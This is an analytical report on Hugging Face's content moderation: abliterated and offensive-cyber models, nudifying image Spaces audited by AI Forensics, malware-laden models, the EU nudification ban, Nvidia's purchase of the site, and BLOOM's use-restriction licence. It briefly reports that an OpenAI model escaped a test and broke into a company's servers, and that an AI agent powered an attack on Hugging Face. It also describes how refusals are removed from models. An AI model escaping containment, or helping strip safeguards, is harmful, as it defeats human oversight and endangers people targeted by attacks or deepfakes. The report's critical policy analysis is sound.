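One clause that could apply more broadly requires users, before uploading a model, to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas elsewhere labels this a duty on Australian users, but the sentence it quotes has no such limit. Read literally, the clause would probably prohibit users from removing all of a model's refusals and uploading it with no other safeguard. There is no sign that Hugging Face applies it that way.

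### Unrestricted models and attack tools

The rule on hacking depends on what a model is "designed" for, which is hard to establish from the weights. Abliteration weakens refusals of every kind, so it doesn't show what a model is for. Further training on hacking tasks, or the maker's own description, is usually what distinguishes a model built for attack.

GitHub faces a similar problem with software for making deepfakes. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy lists what the company considers, including how a project is configured and marketed, its documentation, the sites it links to and the help its maintainers give users. This approach is sensible because no single piece of evidence decides the case. But it takes a lot of work per project, and Hugging Face hosts about three million models.

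*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how Hugging Face treated two abliterated versions of GLM-5.3 from one developer, Audnai. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down the version whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". The other version, without those words in its name, was still available in November. Users had to accept conditions to get its files, and Audnai reported that it refused just 7.5% of harmful requests.

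If the two models are much alike, Hugging Face mostly removed a description and left a similar capability available. That might still do some good, because people looking for an attack tool search for words like "offensive". But it also rewards uploaders for describing their models less candidly, as the volunteers had already learned to do when they hid Civitai's likeness models under names such as "Test model".

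The company didn't apply even this distinction consistently. Stokel-Walker found another GLM-5.3 derivative that its maker, dealignai, described as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested on writing ransomware and keyloggers, programs that secretly record what someone types. Hugging Face didn't answer when he asked why it had removed one such model and left others. The site had more than 6,500 tagged models in July, and he reported only the one removal in October.

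Capability might be a better basis for deciding which models to gate. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3's attacks on browser flaws worked 12% of the time, so an abliterated copy deserves more caution than an abliterated model from 2023, whatever its name. A host could use published tests of the original models to identify the few most capable ones, then apply stricter rules to altered versions of them. This would still inconvenience legitimate users, but staff wouldn't have to guess each uploader's intentions.

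### Uneven enforcement

Hugging Face has long been inconsistent about which models it removes. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the company had taken down models that imitated the Chinese president singing but left up similar models of Joe Biden. A co-founder justified one removal by citing both the terms of a separate piece of software, which prohibited political uses, and Hugging Face's own rule against impersonation without consent. That rule seems to apply equally to the Biden models. Hugging Face was banned in China at the time and called the ban "regrettable", but nothing shows that the ban motivated the removals.

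The archive of likeness models from Civitai was a clearer test, since Hugging Face explicitly forbids sexual content made without consent. Many of the models were still available in July 2025, more than a week after 404 Media revealed the archive. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens explicitly intended for sexual images of female celebrities. One produced a teenage-looking likeness of an actress and had been up for almost five months.

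Transformer sent Hugging Face links to all the models it had reviewed. The company removed some of them, left others, and did not ban the accounts that had uploaded most of them. Its head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, said the team was always working to identify content that broke the guidelines and encouraged people to report it. She didn't say whether the company searched for such models itself. Hugging Face was worth over $4.5 billion and its investors included Google, Amazon and Nvidia, so a lack of money doesn't easily explain the delay.

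Hugging Face seems to act faster when a file endangers the person downloading it. On November 27, 2026, the security firm malspark reported five "uncensored" models that could infect users' computers with malware. By then, the models had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Two days later, *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (Dobler, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had blocked all five.

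Malware is easier to judge than a model without refusals, because hardly anybody has a legitimate reason to hide malware in a chatbot. Hugging Face also has a partner, Protect AI, that scans uploads for malicious code and lets users see the results, according to the *Hugging Face* guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Models that reproduce real people's likenesses mostly harm people who don't use the site and seldom know there is anything to report.

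Most of these cases come from journalists and security firms, who look for failures. The cases don't show how many models Hugging Face removes without publicity. But in the likeness and malware cases, the company acted after an outsider gave it a specific list. It could probably have found the likeness models itself, since a public website let anyone search them.

### The AI Forensics audit

Hugging Face also runs models. Its "Spaces" are demos that people can use in a browser without a graphics card or any technical skill. Many are free and run on Hugging Face's computers, so the company supplies computing as well as storage for them.

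*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), written for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, examined the safeguards on Spaces. On June 25, 2026, the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generation task, up to 100 for each. They then used a language model, GLM-5.2, to read the source code of the Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% of these had any check on their output, usually the explicit-image filter that came with Stable Diffusion. None checked the user's request or uploaded picture.

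They next tested the models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces, giving each an AI-generated picture of a person and an undisguised request to undress her. Seven of the nine complied. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) notes that Gemini and ChatGPT refuse this kind of request.

To find out what people ask for, the researchers put up their own image-editing Spaces. For a week they logged each request and returned an error message instead of an image. After removing duplicates, they had 1,081 submissions in 33 languages. Google's open model Gemma 4 sorted these by subject and classified 73% as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about 655, or 61% of all submissions) were attempts to undress or sexualise the person in the uploaded picture. Women made up 95% of the people targeted in this way.

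About 6.7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 53, targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable person, so most victims were not celebrities, though the researchers couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people. The requests evidently reached the Spaces, which suggests that Hugging Face did not filter them beforehand.

Each part of the audit has limits:

- GLM-5.2 could have misread some of the code, and a Space may send requests to an outside service with its own filter. The researchers also don't give the number of Spaces behind the 3% figure.
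- Nine models and one request are enough to show that the capability is common among popular tools, but not to estimate a rate for the whole site.
- The 1,081 submissions are not 1,081 people. Someone who got an error might have reworded the request and tried again, and would then count twice.
- The researchers checked a sample of Gemma 4's classifications by hand but report no error rate.

The 73% figure is good evidence of heavy demand for sexual content on an unmoderated image-editing Space, but much weaker evidence about Spaces in general, and it doesn't mean that 73% of what people do on Hugging Face is sexual. Bouchaud and Semenzin call it a lower bound because they didn't advertise their Spaces as sexual, but that doesn't follow. People who want to remove a background from a photograph have plenty of other tools, while people whose requests ChatGPT has refused have a reason to try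 every new Space they find.

The researchers told Hugging Face about their findings before publication and planned to include some of its feedback in the report. They don't report the company's reply separately, so it isn't clear which findings it accepts or what it changed. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content online.

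Moderating Spaces should be easier than moderating weights. Once Hugging Face disables a Space, nobody can keep using it there, but people who have downloaded a model can keep using it after the company removes it. Hugging Face could require an output filter on every public image-editing demo that runs on its computers. Filters make mistakes, and users could still run the models at home, but many people in the experiment were probably using a free website because they couldn't or didn't want to run the models themselves.

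### The case for hosting less restricted models

A security incident in July 2026 gave Hugging Face its own reason to value models that refuse less. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* that an AI agent had powered a cyberattack on the company. Techdirt's *Hugging face stories* links to statements from Hugging Face and OpenAI, and to a CNN report that an OpenAI model had escaped from a test and broken into a company's servers.

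Closed models refused to help with Hugging Face's investigation. To analyse an attack, investigators may have to show a model the intruder's code and ask what it does, which can look much like a request for help with an attack. A defender with an open model doesn't have to persuade a provider to allow the request during an emergency, and can keep sensitive records on its own machines.

This is a strong argument for having capable open models that will do security work, but a weaker one for hosting every abliterated model without a gate, because a security team can plan ahead and wait a day for approval. Closed developers could also give verified defenders broader access, although a small company might struggle to get it in time.

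Delangue's argument that researchers can learn from badly behaved models also applies here. A public page with a model card, a discussion and a named uploader is easier to study than a file passed in a private chat. If Hugging Face banned all uncensored models, some would move to places where nobody labels or reports anything, as GPT-4chan did when a user copied it to an archive.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that these models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities, according to the Chinese-language report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). But he told Stokel-Walker that they are "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He said determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but mass distribution makes the modified models available to everyone else too. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks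 the benefits don't outweigh the risks.

Woodward's point about convenience is probably the most relevant to a host. If access to the most capable altered models required manual approval, researchers and defenders could still get them. But someone other than the uploader would have to approve requests, because a person who advertises a model for writing ransomware is a poor judge of who should have it.

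None of this supports the case for nudifying Spaces. A researcher who needs to test an image model's safeguards can do so without a free public service for undressing strangers in photographs. Bouchaud and Semenzin want Hugging Face to stop people from using AI to make sexual content from pictures of real people who haven't consented, which its policy already forbids. They don't object to AI-generated sexual content as such.

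### The EU ban on nudifying tools

The European Union has now legislated on part of this. On June 16, 2026, the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems for making intimate images of people without their consent, as part of a package of amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Euronews' *L'UE interdit les outils de « nudification »* (2026) reported the ban on December 2, the day it was due to take effect.

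As Bouchaud and Semenzin summarise it, the ban covers systems that are designed to produce such images or that lack reasonable safeguards against producing them. It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It applies to companies that develop the systems and to people who use them to make intimate images of real people. In their summary, they don't mention companies that host other people's models.

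The ban is harder to apply to downloadable weights. The AI Act treats a model as a component of an AI system rather than a system in itself, so an uploader could argue that the ban doesn't cover a file that nobody has built into an application. Stan made a similar criticism in July, writing that the ban was aimed at apps while the tools behind them were on Hugging Face.

A Space is much closer to what the law describes, because it is a working system that anyone in the EU can use. The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices, so releasing the code wouldn't protect its maker. But the maker may be an anonymous hobbyist outside Europe, and it is unsettled whether Hugging Face, which supplies the computers, shares responsibility for missing safeguards.

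Even if it doesn't, the ban may give Hugging Face more to do. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a host is generally not liable for users' illegal content until it knows the content is there, and must then act promptly. If a nudifying Space is itself illegal, a report like AI Forensics' could trigger that obligation. Hugging Face would have to respond to each notice, but the law would not oblige it to search for every similar Space.

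In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) call for the law to go further. They searched 200 websites and found 50 members of the European Parliament depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. They argue that EU rules depend too heavily on victims finding and reporting the material, and set no fixed deadline for removal, while the United States and Britain require it within 48 hours. In October they recommended extending the ban to the misuse of open-weight models and requiring hosts and payment providers to check what they support. Until the EU adopts similar rules, Hugging Face's duty to look for these tools before anyone complains will rest mostly on its own policy.

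## Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

Nvidia may soon be able to rewrite that policy. On September 3, 2026, it announced an agreement to buy all of Hugging Face. The purchase, which has not closed yet, would give one company the final say over the site's content rules, search results and removals.

### From many owners to one

Three French entrepreneurs founded Hugging Face in New York in 2016, according to the German broadcaster DW. Besides Google, Amazon and Nvidia, its backers included AMD, Intel, Qualcomm and Salesforce, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). Having several chip makers as backers gave Hugging Face some protection, because if one had tried to turn the site to its own advantage, the others would have objected.

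Early in 2026, Nvidia wanted to invest another $500 million in Hugging Face. Hugging Face refused because it didn't want a single dominant investor swaying its decisions, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will ‘Remain an Open Platform’* (Yildirim, 2026). At the $7 billion valuation the newspaper gave, the money would have bought only about 7% of the company, on top of whatever Nvidia already held.

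About eight months later, Hugging Face agreed to sell the whole company to Nvidia. In a joint interview transcribed in CNBC's *Nvidia Founder & CEO Jensen Huang and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue* (2026), Delangue said he had realised over the summer that open-source AI was at a turning point and needed more resources, and that he had approached Huang first. Neither man addressed the earlier objection to a dominant investor, though Delangue said Hugging Face would keep running as a neutral platform inside Nvidia.

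Huang said there were other bidders, and SiliconANGLE says Salesforce was reportedly one of them. Without Nvidia's bid, Hugging Face might well have ended up with a different owner, perhaps one that doesn't sell chips.

Fortune (2026) described the deal as Nvidia's second-largest ever, behind a roughly $20 billion licensing and hiring deal with the chip startup Groq. Nvidia presumably expects most of its return to come from selling more chips.

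### Terms and approvals

Nvidia set out the terms in a Form 8-K, the notice that listed American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission after a major event. As The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* (2026) summarises the filing, Nvidia would pay about $11.9 billion for the company and give up to $1 billion in shares to employees who move to Nvidia. Nvidia expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it.

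The US Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The inquiry runs alongside a longer investigation of Nvidia's conduct. As of October 29, the department had not publicly issued a second request, a formal demand for information that prolongs a merger review, according to a report on Taiwan's Yam News.

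Regulators have stopped an Nvidia acquisition before. The US Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2021 to block Nvidia's $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm, and two months later Nvidia (2022) reported that the parties had ended the agreement because of "significant regulatory challenges". The Italian technology company noze, in *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, cautions against treating the two cases as equivalent. Arm's designs go into the chips of Nvidia's competitors, while Hugging Face distributes finished models. According to noze, authorities reviewing deals like the Hugging Face one typically ask for interoperability and equal access.

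Such conditions could make some of Nvidia's promises binding. But they would address competition, so they probably wouldn't cover how Hugging Face handles harmful models.

### What Nvidia promised

Nvidia made its commitments in the filing and in Huang (2026), *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, a post on the company's blog. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a web page that tracks whether executives keep their word, counts four:

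1. Hugging Face will remain an open platform for the whole AI ecosystem.
2. Model makers and users can keep uploading and downloading the models and datasets they choose. In the blog post, Huang promised support for open models "from every model builder".
3. The site will continue to support other companies' chips. Huang added that developers would also choose their own software frameworks and cloud providers.
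4. Nobody will have to use Nvidia's computing power to build on Hugging Face or deploy models through it.

The fourth promise is not in the filing. Inside the Suits treats it as Huang's personal commitment, which matters because Nvidia announced in November that he had resigned as chief executive and director. But Huang also made the promise on Nvidia's official blog, so the company can't easily disown it. Colette Kress, the finance chief, is running Nvidia while the board looks for a successor, who may care less about open models than Huang did.

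Developers have no obvious way to enforce any of the four promises. In 2025, Nvidia bought SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers. AI specialists then worried about losing access, and Nvidia made a similar promise to keep the software open. The Justice Department is looking at that purchase too, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site.

### What it left open

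Huang mentioned platform safety once in the post, in a list of things Nvidia's engineering could help improve, and gave no details. Nvidia made no commitment about who would moderate the site, how many moderators it would employ, how search would rank models, or whether uncensored models would stay available without a gate.

The later entries that Inside the Suits had logged by mid-November concern Huang's share gifts and his resignation. Nvidia didn't mention Hugging Face in the resignation filing. In late September, Nvidia and Anthropic released a security tool for AI agents, meant to stop attacks like the one on Hugging Face in July. The tool may protect the site, but it doesn't affect which models the site distributes.

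The second promise could even hinder moderation. Taken literally, a right to upload and download whatever one chooses conflicts with Hugging Face's existing content policy, so Nvidia presumably meant it to apply within the current rules. But if Nvidia later restricted access to abliterated models, their makers could cite the promise in objecting.

Search ranking matters for safety as well as business, because a host can make a risky model harder to find without deleting it. Nvidia has released more than 500 models on Hugging Face and calls itself the largest contributor of open models and data there, so after the purchase it would rank its own models against everyone else's. Morningstar, an investment research firm, raised a possible conflict of interest but considered the deal wise.

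### Nvidia's incentives

Nvidia benefits when people run models on its chips, whether or not the models refuse any requests. Huang told CNBC that cloud companies make up half of Nvidia's business and that open models largely drive the other half. Nvidia also has a defensive motive because, as Yildirim points out, two of its big customers, Google and OpenAI, are designing their own chips. A company that builds on open models is more likely to keep buying from Nvidia, particularly if those models are easiest to use with Nvidia's hardware.

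This gives Nvidia a reason to want many downloads, but little reason to protect uncensored models in particular. 10a Labs counted roughly 12,200 uncensored models and copies by March 2026, which is about 0.4% of the three million models now on the site. Their share of downloads could be higher. But someone who could no longer get Dolphin from Hugging Face would probably find it elsewhere or run another model on the same graphics card, so stricter rules would cost Nvidia very little in chip sales.

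A scandal could do Nvidia more harm, because it is the world's most valuable company and already faces antitrust investigations in the United States and France. If someone used a Space on Hugging Face to make a fake nude from a schoolgirl's photograph, the headlines would name Nvidia, and a lawsuit might too. The payment companies that pressured Civitai had a similar exposure, but Nvidia also wants the goodwill of the people who upload models, many of whom dislike restrictions.

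There are other reasons to leave the rules alone. While the Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia would use the site against rivals, removing a competitor's model for safety reasons could look like proof that it would. Hugging Face's founders and staff would also continue to run it, with up to $1 billion to encourage them to stay.

Delangue and Huang both think that wide access makes people safer. Delangue told CNBC that attacks are most dangerous when one side has much better tools than the other. Huang argued that defenders far outnumber attackers, so giving everyone capable open models helps the defenders more. This argument is plausible for software flaws, which defenders can fix once they find them, but it doesn't work for sexual deepfakes, because having the same model doesn't help the woman depicted protect herself.

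Nvidia will therefore probably tighten enforcement first on malware and sexual images of real people, where stricter rules would upset few paying customers, and leave most uncensored text models alone. Its treatment of the most capable models altered for hacking is hardest to predict, because they carry the greatest risk of scandal but are also the models that Huang's argument about defenders most directly supports.

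### The open letter

Nvidia had also tried to influence the law before it agreed to buy Hugging Face. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter that Huang co-authored, appeared on Nvidia's and Microsoft's websites on July 24. Noqta (2026) counted 25 original signers, including Meta, IBM, Mozilla, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. By August 2 the letter had 235 signers, including Amazon and OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

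The signers asked the US government to promote open-weight models and avoid premature restrictions. They compared open weights to open-source software, which underlies most of the internet, and argued that closed models aren't inherently safe, since they can be breached, misused, or fail in ways outsiders can't detect. But they acknowledged that modified versions of an open model are hard to trace or reverse. That difficulty is much of the case for restricting some releases, and it remains even if closed models are also unsafe.

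The immediate worry was a possible ban on Chinese models. Fortune (2026) asked whether the big AI companies really wanted those models to stay available, since some of the companies compete with them. Willison saw the letter as an attempt to prevent limits imposed in the name of safety, and thought the concern was reasonable.

Owning Hugging Face will give Nvidia another commercial reason to lobby against limits on open-source AI or on models from China. Nvidia warned investors in the September filing that such limits could hurt Hugging Face's business. Stan (2026) reports in *American models broke into Hugging Face* that Chinese models accounted for 41% of the site's downloads over the previous year.

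Such lobbying could affect safety norms more widely than a grant can. If governments impose few restrictions, developers and hosting sites will keep deciding for themselves what to release and remove. There is no good evidence yet that the letter changed any government's decision, and companies that already sold or used open models needed little persuading. But developers who oppose restrictions can cite the letter's long list of respectable companies.

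### How to tell whether the owner changed anything

Some changes after closing would be evidence of Nvidia's influence, though each could have another cause.

| Change at Hugging Face | What it would suggest | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| A rule or staff-run gate for models without refusals | Nvidia wants to avoid scandal | More capable models, or a new law |
| Output filters on all public image-editing Spaces | The same | The EU ban on nudifying tools |
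| Faster and more consistent removals | Nvidia is paying for more moderators | Pressure from regulators or the press |
| Uncensored models fall in search, or Nvidia's own models rise | Nvidia's preferences affect ranking | Changes in what users download |
| Chinese models disappear | Nvidia gives way to political pressure | A legal ban |

Timing would help separate these explanations. The EU ban took effect in December 2026, and Nvidia doesn't expect to close the deal before 2027, so any filters Hugging Face adds before the closing are more likely to be a response to the law. A rule that appears soon after the closing, with no new law and no similar change at other hosting sites, would be much better evidence of Nvidia's influence. Researchers could use the April 2025 content policy as a baseline, and measure enforcement by reporting the same kinds of model before and after the sale and timing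 each removal.

noze suggests three technical checks: whether model cards can still include instructions for rival chips, whether the site's programming interface stays the one that existing software uses, and whether users can still redirect that software to another server. The last would limit any owner's power over safety. Hugging Face's software library downloads from huggingface.co by default, but changing one setting points it to a mirror, a copy of the files kept elsewhere. A developer who wanted a model that Nvidia had removed could use a mirror that still had it, while anyone who never touched the setting would get only what Nvidia allowed.

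## BLOOM's use restrictions and what became of them

A licence can cover every copy of a model, including those on mirror sites and home computers, whereas Hugging Face's owners can make rules only for their own platform. In 2022, BigScience, a research project that Hugging Face had started, released a language model called BLOOM under a licence that forbids 13 kinds of use. Anyone who shares the model or a modified version of it must pass on the same restrictions.

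### Training BLOOM on a public supercomputer

BigScience began with talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and two French public bodies. GENCI provides national supercomputers, and IDRIS runs one of them, Jean Zay, near Paris. As Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues recount in *BigScience* (2022), companies were training most large language models in private, and the founders wanted one that outside researchers could examine.

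More than 1,000 volunteer researchers joined working groups on subjects from engineering to law. BLOOM has 176 billion weights and handles 46 languages, and its final training run lasted from March 11 to July 6, 2022. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that BigScience estimated the public computing grant's value at €3 million. That is more than a thousand times the rough value of the chip time Crusoe Cloud gave Dolphin 2.9. Hugging Face provided storage and some of the computing for smaller BLOOM models, according to the project's paper, *BLOOM* (2022).

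### Who wanted the restrictions

The public funders don't seem to have asked for the use restrictions. GENCI's *Delivery of the largest "open science" multilingual language model ever produced* (2022) mentions once that the licence prohibits malicious uses. The four French officials it quotes talk about the supercomputer, open access, energy use and cooperation between the state and companies. The grant's paperwork could have included a condition about restrictions, but the participants don't mention one when they explain how they chose the licence.

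The applicants had named responsibility as one of the project's values in their grant request, along with openness and inclusion. People applying for public money tend to write what they think the funder wants to read, so the funders may have had a little influence on that wording. But most ways of running a project responsibly don't involve a list of forbidden uses.

Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022) explain in *Social Context of LLMs* how the project arrived at the list. Participants wanted researchers everywhere to be able to study BLOOM, but they worried about misuse. They first discussed a non-commercial licence, but they found commercial use hard to define, and whether a use made money often had little to do with how much harm it might cause. They decided to forbid particular uses instead.

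Three of the article's five authors worked at Hugging Face. Another, Danish Contractor, had already proposed such licences in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020). The restrictions therefore came from Hugging Face staff, licensing advocates and other volunteers, and the funders accepted them. The grant still mattered because it helped produce a famous model that carried the new kind of licence. Without public computing, the same people would probably have written a similar licence, but fewer developers would have heard of it.

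### What the licence requires

ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of licences, gives the full text of the *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* (RAIL stands for Responsible AI License). The licence lets users copy, change, sell or host BLOOM without paying. It prohibits using the model to break the law, exploit minors, harass or impersonate people, give medical advice, or help predict whether someone will commit a crime. Users also may not publish text it generates without disclosing that a machine wrote it.

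Anyone who distributes BLOOM or a derivative has to do three things:

- include the restrictions as an enforceable term in their own licence or contract
- give recipients a copy of BLOOM's licence
- require their own users to obey the restrictions

"Derivative" covers fine-tunes of BLOOM and new models trained on its output to perform similarly. Offering access over the internet counts as distribution. Developers must pass on the use restrictions but can otherwise choose their own terms. Some open-source software licences have a similar requirement, called copyleft, to keep source code open. BigScience borrowed the method to keep its restrictions in force.

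The licence restricts what people do with BLOOM but doesn't set rules for how the model must behave. It would let a developer like Hartford train BLOOM to answer every request and publish the result, as long as the new model carried the same use restrictions. BigScience also reserved the right to remotely restrict use by anyone who breaks the rules, but it has no practical way to do that once someone has downloaded the weights.

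### Stable Diffusion and the growth of restricted licences

Within months, the image model Stable Diffusion came out under a licence adapted from BLOOM's, according to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*. The initiative, which promotes these licences, then helped BigScience write a version for any model.

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, measured how RAIL licences then spread on Hugging Face. These licences covered 1% of models with a licence in September 2022 (209 models), 10% in January 2023 and 24% in January 2024 (41,700 models). Only the permissive Apache licence was more common, at 38.1%. Another 3,566 models had Meta's Llama 2 licence, which also restricts use.

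Text-to-image models were the most common type to use RAIL licences, which McDuff and colleagues attribute to Stable Diffusion. Most developers of these models probably kept the licence of the model they started from, so the numbers don't show that 41,700 developers deliberately chose restrictions. RAIL licences were only the fourth most common type by downloads, so many of the most popular models did not use them.

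The share has fallen since. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 114,797 of the 605,367 licensed models in April 2025 (19.0%) had licences written specially for AI, which commonly restrict use. Among licensed models added between January 2024 and April 2025, the share was about 16%, if one subtracts January 2024's RAIL and Llama 2 models from the 114,797 and that month's total from the 605,367.

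This estimate of the share among new models is rough because the two teams sorted licences differently, and Jewitt and colleagues couldn't classify 13.5% of theirs. More than a million other models had no recorded licence, so the share of all new uploads was lower. The estimate also stops in April 2025.

### Llama's terms and the permissive alternative

By then, several leading developers were releasing models with no list of forbidden uses. The table compares some well-known examples.

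| Licence | Models | Forbidden uses | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience RAIL | BLOOM | 13 listed uses | Pass the restrictions on |
| Llama 2 licence | Meta's Llama 2 | An acceptable use policy, including a ban on military uses | Credit Meta; get a separate licence if the service has over 700 million monthly users |
| Apache 2.0 | Alibaba's Qwen3, OpenAI's gpt-oss | None | Keep the notices and mark changed files |
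| MIT | DeepSeek R1 | None | Keep the copyright and permission notice |

Meta's limit on very large services protects its business from rivals and has little to do with safety. Permissive terms attract companies because their lawyers already know them and have no list of uses to interpret. DeepSeek put restrictions much like BLOOM's on its V3 model in December 2024, then released R1 under the MIT licence a month later.

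Developers can be cautious in training, in the licence, in both or in neither, so a model with a permissive licence may still refuse many requests. On Nous's RefusalBench, gpt-oss-20b, whose licence forbids no uses, refused far more requests than Hermes 4 405B, which falls under Meta's acceptable use policy.

### How licences change within a model family

When people upload a fine-tune to Hugging Face, they can record which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* joins these records into family trees. Each link runs from a parent model to a child, which may be a fine-tune, an adapter, a compressed copy or a merge. IBM's granite-3.1, for example, had 18 children, 13 of them compressed copies and five fine-tunes. Two of the fine-tunes had children of their own, and the family reached five generations, while some other families reached nearly 40.

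The researchers then compared related models' metadata, the short labels that record a model's licence, languages, task and so on. They represented each model by how often each term appeared in its labels, giving rare terms more weight, and measured how similar these profiles were. Related models were more alike than random pairs, but two fine-tunes of the same parent were more like each other than either was like the parent. If people changed labels at random, the two fine-tunes would differ more from each other than from the parent, because each would have its own set of changes. Fine-tuners evidently tend to make the same changes.

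The researchers could compare the licences of parent and child models on 320,065 links, and the licences differed on 14.98% of them, or about 48,000. For each pair of common licences, the researchers checked which direction of change was more frequent. They then looked for an order of licences that would fit as many of these directions as possible. The best order of 20 licences fitted 132 of 140 directions and 84% of all the individual changes.

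Google's Gemma licence came first in that order, followed by the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 licences and two associated with Stable Diffusion. MIT was ninth, BLOOM's licence eleventh and Apache thirteenth. Changes therefore ran mostly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Derivatives that dropped Gemma's licence most often switched to Apache or MIT, even though it requires anyone who shares a derivative to include the Gemma agreement. That agreement bans several uses, including sexual chatbots, while Apache and MIT ban none.

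About 85% of fine-tuned models kept their parent's licence, but many of those parents had permissive licences, so the remaining 15% doesn't show how often restricted models lose their restrictions. A changed licence is also not always a breach, because BLOOM's licence lets a fine-tuner use other terms that contain the restrictions, and a one-word label can't show whether the new terms include them. The study also misses fine-tunes whose makers didn't record a parent, as someone hiding a model's origin would do.

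Model cards get shorter too. About a third of all models had no card. Where both parent and child had one, the child's was about 5,000 characters shorter on average, or roughly half the length. About 30% of derivatives, mainly fine-tunes and adapters, had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", probably because the training software wrote them. Derivatives also listed fewer languages, and changes to the languages listed strongly favoured English. A short card may be adequate if it links to the parent's, but people who read only the child's card are less likely to see the original warnings.

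### How licences change when a model goes into an application

Jewitt and colleagues traced models one step further, into software on GitHub. They took 9,112 models with more than 20 likes on Hugging Face and searched GitHub for Python files that named them. Because a name might appear only in a comment, they analysed the structure of the code to check that it ran the model. This left 6,999 models and about 136,000 code repositories. They then scanned each repository's licence and notice files.

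Of 362,424 links between a model's licence and an application's, the team judged 128,568 (35.5%) to be in conflict. In 85% of the conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of the links from models with AI-specific licences led to an application with the same kind of licence.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the team's assumption that an application must include the original terms of an AI-specific licence even if the developer's own code is under another licence. Under the European Commission's compatibility rules, which were not written with AI licences in mind, the conflict rate was only 3.2%. Many applications also download the model from Hugging Face when they run, without distributing the weights. Their developers may have to notify users of the restrictions, but can still license their own code however they like.

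The scans also have limits, because they found nearly four licences per repository on average, some presumably from other people's bundled software, and could miss a warning in the ordinary documentation. The study is therefore better evidence that few application developers repeat a model's restrictions than that a third of them are breaking the law. The team's software could find a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts, so developers could often have complied with the terms without choosing another model.

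### How a restriction disappears

An invented example shows how both kinds of change can remove BLOOM's ban on medical advice:

1. BigScience releases BLOOM with the ban in its licence.
2. A developer fine-tunes BLOOM on patients' questions and uploads the result under the MIT licence, with a model card generated by the training software. The developer has broken BLOOM's licence by leaving out the restrictions.
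3. A programmer finds the fine-tune, sees that it is under the MIT licence and uses it in a symptom checker. The programmer publishes the code under Apache 2.0.

The restriction may still apply in law, since the fine-tuner can't give away rights that BigScience never granted. But it can hardly deter the programmer, who checked the licence and saw no ban, or the patients using the symptom checker, who won't see one either. If the fine-tuner had copied the list into the new licence, the programmer would at least have had to decide whether to ignore it.

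### Can anyone enforce the restrictions?

Supporters think a licence can influence people without a lawsuit. In *Stronger Together*, Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues (2023) argue that software developers understand the GNU General Public License as an expression of a community's values and mostly respect it for that reason. They hope that lists of forbidden uses will become a similar norm in AI. The RAIL Initiative calls the restrictions a deterrent even when nobody is enforcing them, because enforcement is always possible. Four Hugging Face employees wrote *Stronger Together* with the company's funding, so they were defending an approach their employer had helped create.

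The comparison with software is weaker than it looks. Developers who share code under the GNU licence usually want others to share improvements, and they can see whether a product's source code is available. It is much harder to see whether someone used a language model to harass a neighbour. McDuff and colleagues' interviews show why four developers chose restrictive licences, but not whether users obeyed them. Lin and colleagues found that many web applications breach their models' licences.

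Courts have enforced open-source licences. Pistilli and colleagues cite *Jacobsen v. Katzer* in the United States and *Welte v. Sitecom* in Germany, but both cases concerned the terms for copying and sharing software. The paper cites no ruling against anyone for using an AI model in a forbidden way. Most such licences also depend on a valid copyright, and it is unsettled whether copyright can cover model weights, since an automatic training process produces them.

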